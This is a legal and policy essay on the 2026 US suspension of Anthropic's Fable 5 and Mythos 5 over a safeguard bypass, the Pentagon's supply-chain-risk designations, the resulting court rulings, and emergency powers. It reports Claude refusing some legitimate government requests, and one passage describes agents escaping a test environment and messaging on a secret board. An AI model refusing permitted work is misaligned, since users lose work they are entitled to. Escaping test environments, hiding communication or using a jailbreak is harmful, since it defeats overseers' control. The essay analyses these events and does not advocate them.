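Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable off the market for everyone and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. The order of events supports this reading. Officials had first asked Anthropic to take the models down. After the letter, one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. When Lutnick first relaxed the order, on 26 June, he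 allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 along with "their foreign national employees", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. He would hardly have included those employees in the first exemption if nationality had been his main concern.

The shutdown also affected people working on security. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while it was evaluating them. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban because it had taken the best models away from defenders. A British member of parliament said that UK hospitals had been using Fable. Several European politicians saw the shutdown as a lesson about dependence.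 Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

### Two accounts of the bypass

The day after the order, David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI chief, gave the administration's version on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that Fable's safeguards could fail, a flaw he described as serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. By his account, the government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. Sacks also denied that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon.

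Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the evening of the order. According to the statement, officials had given the company only oral evidence of a narrow bypass, and the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor software flaws that were already known. Other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

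Despite the tone of their dispute, both sides accepted that a bypass existed, that officials had asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had kept selling it until the letter came. They disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was and how much chance Anthropic had to respond.

The public evidence about the danger favours Anthropic, though most of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic protects Fable partly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block risky requests. It had set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that a user who got slightly past the boundary would still reach nothing dangerous. By its account, the Amazon technique got only as far as this margin. In one case Fable had not only named a flaw but written code showing how to exploit it, which the company's first statement did not mention.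 But when Anthropic repeated the exercise with eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, all of them could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

Those tests measured what the bypass had produced in one report. They could not show what a determined attacker might have obtained with more time, which may have been what worried officials. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. News reports also mentioned a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the technique. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that nobody has explained the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House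 never raised it with the company.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic received. Officials told reporters that they had spent hours on Friday asking the company to cooperate and that the order was a last resort. The company's source said the 90-minute demand came without any earlier sign that the government saw a threat to national security. In either version, Anthropic could not have fixed the problem in time, since the improved classifier took about two weeks. It could have suspended access for a few days, and a source close to the government's thinking said that such a pause would have prevented the whole affair. This is the administration's best argument, because a company that had itself called Mythos-class models too dangerous for general release could have been expected to take such a warning seriously, even a poorly documented one. Anthropic answered that every safeguard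 in the industry has narrow gaps, and that if each one justified a recall, nobody could release a new model.

The government's treatment of other companies added to doubts about its motives. An administration official told Axios that other models posed no comparable threat because none exceeded the level set by Mythos. But Anthropic's evidence indicated that the abilities described in Amazon's report were available in other models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, said he could not tell whether this was legal warfare against one company or extreme hawkishness about security.

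### The legal basis, link by link

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick relied on several provisions, and the order was fully lawful only if each one covered what Anthropic did when it answered a customer's question.

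The government used an "is informed" letter, a notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. BIS normally publishes draft rules and invites comments, but it can issue these letters without doing so and keep their contents confidential. It has often used them to stop chipmakers selling particular products to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* therefore finds nothing new in the form of the order, but calls its breadth unprecedented. A typical letter to a chipmaker covers named buyers, whereas Anthropic's covered every foreign national.

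As his authority from Congress, Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 Act, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A frontier model that can break into software is a reasonable candidate, but the same section requires interagency review and public notice before a technology is identified as emerging. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether his department had taken these steps. Their letter, published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), also asked what evidence he had and what would persuade him to lift the order. Commerce could reply that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait for a full review. That is a fair argument for briefly delaying the review and notice,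 but not for skipping them.

Lutnick also cited 15 C.F.R. 744.22, which fits the order less well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote this regulation in 2021 to stop exports that would help foreign military intelligence. Its text, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, names countries including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela. It does not list Canada, Japan or Britain, yet the order applied to their citizens too. Commerce would probably defend this by citing the risk of diversion. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* explains that paragraph (b) lets BIS demand a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up in military-intelligence hands. A Chinese officer could, for example, open an account in Toronto under a false name. But the same could happen with almost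 any online service, and if that possibility were enough, the list of countries would limit nothing. Lutnick also did not explain which military-intelligence use he had in mind.

The last link is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The regulations cover sending an item abroad and, inside the United States, the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner. A customer who uses Fable types a prompt, the model runs on servers that Anthropic controls or rents, and a reply comes back. The model itself never moves. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and a former Justice Department lawyer, separated three things that the government might be trying to control:

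- The model's weights are the billions of numbers that make it work. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. They are plainly technology, but customers never receive them, so a control on weights would bind only foreign employees who handle them.
- Its outputs are the replies. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. A reply that explained how to build such a tool might qualify, but a reply that corrected a student's essay would not.
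- Access is the ability to send the model prompts at all, whatever comes back. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that stays on an American company's servers. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend it to remote access of this kind, a step that would have been unnecessary if the power already existed.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the government's authority "plausible". The government could argue that dangerous outputs are exports, that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them, and that it therefore had to block foreign access altogether. This argument depends on whether the filters worked, a factual question that the two sides disputed.

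*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more sceptical. It cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The essay then draws a comparison with ordinary software, which programmers write as readable source code and a computer turns into object code that people can barely understand. Giving a foreigner source code in the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a patient engineer can work backwards from object code to source code.

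Commerce's best reply concerns distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. Commerce could argue that repeated access slowly transfers the technology. But distillation works backwards from a product, much as the laborious recovery of source code does, and if the regulations do not treat that recovery as a release, it is hard to see why they would treat distillation as one. The essay also rejects the theory based on outputs, because Lutnick's letter imposed a licence on the two models by name and did not identify any dangerous category of output.

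The two analyses disagree less than the words "plausible" and "strained" suggest. Both doubt that ordinary use of a model is an export. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to infer its legal basis, while the Harvard essay could examine the provisions Lutnick had chosen. Rozenshtein's argument for the government supports a more limited order, aimed at dangerous outputs and backed by evidence about the filters. Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the actual letter stood on "very shaky legal ground" and might also conflict with the First Amendment, since courts have treated published code as protected speech.

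Anthropic would also have had difficulties in court. The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and the Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on this exemption. But Anthropic's main argument would have been that its customers never receive the model, so it could not easily have claimed that it had already distributed the same model to the public.

The order therefore counts as an exercise of disputed authority. Commerce named a statute, used an established instrument and could offer an argument for each step. The argument is fairly good for foreign employees who work directly with the weights. It is weak for customers abroad who ask Fable to do things like tidy a spreadsheet, and almost everyone the order affected was a customer.

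### Withdrawal, and a lawsuit that ended with it

Anthropic negotiated with the government instead of asking a court to settle the question. It sent technical staff to Washington, and after an impasse around 16 June the two sides resumed work on a deal. The company had good reasons to prefer a deal, since it had filed to sell shares to the public, was already suing the government over the Pentagon dispute, and was losing customers to rivals every week it was offline. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected organisations to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he announced in a post that the controls "are withdrawn", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned the next day.

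In exchange, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. In mid-June, officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, a higher standard that most specialists think no developer can meet. By Anthropic's account, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did find the old safeguards that strong, the case for the original order looks even weaker.

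Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work. But in his letter of 26 June, Lutnick counted Anthropic's commitment on future "protocols and standards and releases" as part of the progress that justified relaxing the order, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An export order about two models had helped produce commitments about later ones, which Congress had never authorised anyone to require. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

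On 23 June one customer, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington, DC, to have the order cancelled, and said it would seek an injunction while the case went on. The San Jose, California, company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Legion told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. It said it had a contractual right to use Fable and that the order went beyond the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case and, when asked about it, pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing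 partnership".

The suit ended without a ruling because Legion dropped its claims after Lutnick withdrew the order, as Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge has decided whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, so Commerce could send a similar letter and face the same arguments again. A challenger would also be at a disadvantage because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of federal agencies. That leaves mainly claims that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

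### Requests without an order

In late April, six weeks before the letter, the White House had told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. An official confirmed this anonymously because the conversations were private, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*. The administration was concerned about security and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported Anthropic's reply that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing new partners with the government. Officials later approved the list of 111. The White House's opposition had started a negotiation that no law obliged Anthropic to enter.

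In the second case, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI in June to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two days later OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies.

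OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had started with a limited preview at the government's request, and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It described the partners as organisations whose participation it had "shared with the government", but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them. Even OpenAI's executives could not say how any approval worked. They sent a list and received feedback on it, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*.

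After further CAISI testing and meetings, OpenAI announced on 7 July that it would release the model to everyone two days later. A source told Axios that the administration had given a green light, but a White House official disputed the phrase. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

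In both cases the government relied on informal pressure. Anthropic could have added its 70 partners in April, and OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, without disobeying an order. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic could also lawfully refuse to take Fable down, but after 5:21 p.m. it could be prosecuted for serving a foreign customer without a licence.

OpenAI had its own reason for a phased release, but it was also under pressure from the government. It had been briefing officials for a month. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, had not reached the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework, but the company was unsure that its tests captured everything the model could do. A careful developer might have chosen a short preview without being asked. But Altman told staff that the arrangement was not the company's preferred approach, and OpenAI agreed to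 it two weeks after Commerce had shut down a model from Anthropic, which had turned down a request. That one letter from Commerce was enough to make other developers take its informal requests seriously. An administration official had also told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would need to go through the government before release. One of Axios's sources described the Anthropic order as a "de-facto licensing regime" and predicted that companies would not defy the White House.

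This mixture of motives makes informal pressure difficult to challenge in court. Legion could show a judge a dated letter that named the models, cited provisions and threatened penalties, and ask the judge to cancel it. A business that wanted GPT-5.6 in late June had no such letter. The government would have said that it had required nothing, and OpenAI would have said that it had decided to begin with a preview. To win, the business would have had to prove that the request was a threat and that OpenAI would otherwise have given it access. The second point is hard to prove after *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that social-media users who blamed federal officials for the removal of their posts could not sue, because they had not shown a close enough link between the officials' pressure and the platforms' decisions.

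The company that received the request has better evidence, since its staff were on the calls. But it has the least reason to sue, because it will soon need the same officials' goodwill for another model. Even a willing plaintiff would probably run out of time, since the restriction on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Legion's case shows that a suit against a written order can expire almost as quickly.

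## May the government exclude a developer for the limits it sets on its own model?

When the Commerce Department shut down Fable, Anthropic had been suing the government for three months over military use of its models. Surveillance law and the laws of war limit what the armed forces may do, but no statute determines whether a company that supplies an AI model may set tighter limits on its use, so the supplier and the Pentagon have to settle that in a contract. When Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree, the Pentagon officially classed the company as a security risk. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on whether it could do so.

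### The contract and the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a special version with looser terms than ordinary customers get. The terms allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

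In autumn 2025 the Pentagon insisted on terms allowing it to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to stay within the law would offer little protection. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. According to WFMD, a Pentagon spokesman in February denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement. If that was true, the dispute was more about who would have the final say over Claude's use than about any planned operation.

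Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a prohibition. An Anthropic executive also questioned the use of Claude in an overseas operation. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Michael did not name any step the company had taken to stop it.

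On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth would be treating Claude as too dangerous to use in one case and too valuable to lose in the other. He was still applying informal pressure when Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and the company was legally free to refuse.

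The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### Two laws with the same label

A supply-chain-risk designation excludes a supplier from government systems and related contracts on security grounds. Hegseth made two on 3 March, under separate statutes. According to Lawfare, before then no court had interpreted either statute, and the government was not known to have designated any American company. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in different courts because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations made under one of the statutes.

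| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

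### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon's whole rationale for the first designation came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The Pentagon later dropped that claim. Once Claude is installed on a military system, Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users type. Each new version is a separate model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

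The Pentagon's lawyers also raised the fear that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of its model. They conceded that its technology was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model, but argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted it. Lin held that this did not satisfy the statute, which is about covert attacks by an adversary. A supplier that openly refuses a contract term has done nothing covert, and she saw no reason to expect it to turn to sabotage.

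Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. A retaliation claim concerns an official's reasons, so it can succeed even when the official had the power to act. Anthropic had to show that the First Amendment protected its speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

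Much of the evidence came from the officials themselves. Michael wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In his announcement, Hegseth denounced the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Anthropic had kept the same two limits for two years, and officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage.

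The history of the two limits is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. The Pentagon had changed its policy, and in January Hegseth ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use, so terms that were acceptable in 2025 could have become unacceptable in 2026 whatever Amodei said in public. But the new policy does not explain why Hegseth also tried to bar companies from doing non-military business with Anthropic. His lawyers conceded that no statute allowed this. The wider ban was unlawful, but it was not open breach, because Hegseth never defended it as a necessary violation of the law.

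Lin also found serious procedural failures. The statute required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he asserted without explanation that none were available. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand, which violated its right to due process. Lin thought the company could easily have corrected Michael's mistake about its access to installed models. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

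### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the second designation a month later. The main legal question was what "manipulate" means in the 2018 law. Anthropic argued that the word implies bad intent because it comes after references to sabotage and malicious functions. The majority read it neutrally, as roughly to arrange, operate or control something skilfully. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by deliberately training it to refuse certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

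The majority then had to find a risk to military operations. Claude had sometimes refused government users' requests, and the disagreement over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure what the model would do. According to MeriTalk, Katsas reasoned that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed, because Anthropic could build its contractual limits into Claude through training. This argument doesn't depend on Anthropic controlling a model after delivery.

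The evidence of past refusals is fairly weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved them. In one refusal that Lin described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Still, that case shows that a developer's training can unintentionally block legitimate government work.

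The 2018 law normally gives a company 30 days' notice and a chance to respond before the government excludes it. The Pentagon did not follow those procedures, but the majority called the failure harmless because a response would not have changed Hegseth's decision. It also found no breach of the Constitution. Anthropic had received prompt notice and could contest the exclusion afterwards, and the majority thought the need was urgent because the Iran war began within days of the dispute.

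An awkward consequence of the harmless-error reasoning is that an official's failure to listen matters less the more firmly the official has decided in advance. Lin had refused to assume that Hegseth would have made the same decision with better information. The D.C. Circuit itself had been stricter in August, in a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had labelled a Chinese military company. It held that the government must give notice before imposing such a label unless it can show a specific need for urgency.

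The majority agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's statements and that the exclusion harmed the company. But it found "no causal connection" between the statements and the exclusion, because the Pentagon had acted over Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's ruling, and the two decisions are compatible on the statutes because only one of the laws requires an adversary. They are much harder to reconcile on motive. This may be partly because Lin considered the formal designation together with Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban, which look more like punishment than the narrower exclusion before the D.C. Circuit. But she found evidence of retaliation in the formal designation too, so the courts seem to disagree about why the Pentagon acted.

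Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute, concluding that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who use deception, according to *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade group CCIA. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

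Henderson's reading seems better. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate control over how a product works, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage or malicious functions, and almost every software company would meet that part of the definition. The majority's reading has some support in the text, because the same list includes extracting data without mentioning malice. Henderson's dissent concerned only the statute, so it does not support Lin's finding of retaliation.

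### Who should control a military tool?

The government's best argument is that a private supplier whose policy restricts soldiers' lawful actions has made a decision that belongs to elected officials and the people they appoint. Voters can remove a president who uses the military badly, but they can't remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

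This argument is stronger for AI than for most equipment. A commander can read a contract and plan around its restrictions, but a restriction trained into a model may also affect tasks that nobody meant to prohibit. Tests reduce that uncertainty but do not remove it. Michael's account of the December meeting adds to the concern, because a commander cannot reasonably call a company for permission during an attack. Anthropic's later offers to help with a transition suggest that it did not want to command operations, but they would not help a unit already in combat.

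Anthropic's best argument is that refusing to sell something does not give the seller control over the buyer. The Pentagon remained free to conduct any lawful operation with its own tools or another company's, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors. Anthropic also disclosed its limits before the Pentagon signed anything, and it knew more than its customer about where Claude was likely to fail. If a government can label a supplier a threat for such a refusal, other suppliers may hide their doubts about safety.

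Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer tested the majority's logic on other industries. A logistics company might refuse to send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider might warn that it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay. Either could disrupt a military operation without being a saboteur, and the government already deals with such problems by negotiating or finding another supplier.

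These arguments conflict less than the two sides suggested. Elected officials should decide what the military does, which gives them a good reason to avoid tools whose makers reserve a veto, but not a reason to treat those makers as enemies.

### Refusing to buy and punishing

Lin drew this distinction throughout her ruling. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier and objected to the measures that went further. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a measure concerns work that the government is paying for:

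- If the Pentagon stops buying Claude, it is acting as any dissatisfied customer may.
- If it tells contractors not to use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, it is still controlling what it buys. Otherwise Claude could return through a subcontractor.
- If it forbids those contractors to use Claude for their civilian customers, it gains nothing as a buyer, and the main effect is to damage Anthropic.

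The designation that survived in the D.C. Circuit covers only Pentagon work, so it is much easier to defend than Hegseth's original announcement. But it includes an official finding that the company endangers national security. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the government's actions in February and March, and one partner switched to a rival model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. The Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers could not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin replied that this reason was not in Michael's memo and that existing rules restrict subcontracts with excluded companies.

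Even refusing to buy can be a punishment if the government does it to silence a critic. Lin asked the government's lawyer whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and the lawyer would not answer yes or no. The law already protects contractors from such retaliation, but a company has to prove the motive, and most officials are more careful than Hegseth was about revealing their motives in public.

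### How well the courts worked as a check

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March, less than four weeks after Trump's order. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that the administration let employees and contractors keep using Claude. The suspension was a quick and effective check on the government. When Lin issued her final ruling five months later, she refused even a seven-day delay because the government had complied throughout without identifying any harm.

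The D.C. Circuit, however, refused on 8 April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military AI during a war, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They agreed to hear the case quickly but did not rule until 200 days after Anthropic sued. The Pentagon's deadline for ending its use of Anthropic's products was then five days away, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Even if Anthropic had won, the Pentagon would already have spent months removing Claude.

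Both courts accepted that judges should defer to officials on national security, but Lin deferred only where the Pentagon could point to evidence of a particular danger. The majority in Washington accepted a prediction about what Anthropic might do, and wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The case for deferring on that balance is good, since judges know little about weapons, but it is much weaker for the skipped procedures, because judges are well placed to tell whether an official gave a company the notice the law requires.

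The designations had no end date, so Anthropic could get rulings on them, unlike the customer that challenged the export order. Anthropic also had the money for two lawsuits and the support of former judges, military leaders and rivals' employees. A small supplier might have accepted the Pentagon's terms instead of suing.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing among other things that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because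 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November. Meanwhile, Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic's other federal business, and the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

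## Does the lack of binding rules leave no lawful choice?

Officials called the June order against Anthropic a last resort, and the Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers could not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Neither claimed a right to break the law. But anyone who wanted to defend open breach would have to start from similar claims about danger and inadequate tools, and the argument would run roughly like this:

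1. Frontier AI may cause grave harm before a legislature passes a statute to prevent it.
2. The lawful powers that already exist cannot prevent the harm.
3. The actor, an official or a developer, can prevent it by going outside the law.
4. Waiting for a lawful remedy would be worse than acting.
5. Therefore the actor must go outside the law.

All four premises have to be true of the same case. The conclusion also requires a moral premise, that preventing a grave harm can outweigh the duty to obey the law. Theories of emergency power are attempts to supply that premise.

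The first premise is plausible. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* reports that in the July break-in at Hugging Face, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on their secret message board. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better behaved group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's forecast, and Anthropic's critics have long accused the company of hype. Still, Congress has not moved that fast. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) recounts that two House members, one from each party, released a 269-page draft on frontier AI on 4 June 2026. Six months later, there is still no federal statute.

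However, a general danger does not show that a particular model is about to cause a disaster. The bypass that led to the June order, for example, may have revealed only what other models could already do.

### Which powers do officials already have?

The June letter depended on a disputed reading of export law. A more usual method would have been to add such models to Commerce's control list, which assigns each sensitive item a classification number and licence requirements. A listing is public and applies to every company with a similar item. The Biden administration had planned a classification number for model weights in a wider rule on AI exports, but the department rescinded that rule in May 2025, as the Harvard Law Review essay points out. Officials would now have to write a new entry, which takes time. A listing would also leave open whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export,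 so it would restrict the transfer of weights more effectively than the use of a model over a network.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block many dealings in which foreigners have an interest. In some respects it reaches further than export law, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services. But Congress has barred presidents from using the Act to control "informational materials", such as books and films. A model's replies arguably qualify, and Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over Fable, made this argument in its complaint. The existing emergency order on information technology doesn't help much either, because it is meant to keep risky foreign products out of the United States and tells agencies to identify particular adversaries. The Treasury also has no direct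 equivalent of the letter that bound Anthropic within hours. A ban on dealings with foreigners also would not, in law, stop an American from misusing the model.

Officials could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which mainly helps a government that wants more from a company. It allows the president to put defence orders ahead of other customers' and to demand information from industry. President Biden used it in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs, and Hegseth threatened in February to use it to obtain Claude without restrictions. To stop a model, officials would have to stretch the president's power to allocate materials, services and facilities, perhaps by assigning a developer's data centre to other work. Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay on how governments take control of powerful technology, implies that a president could combine this Act with the export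 laws to bring a private developer under state control fairly quickly. If so, the Act gives officials plenty of power with few limits on its use, and using it would probably lead to another dispute over their authority.

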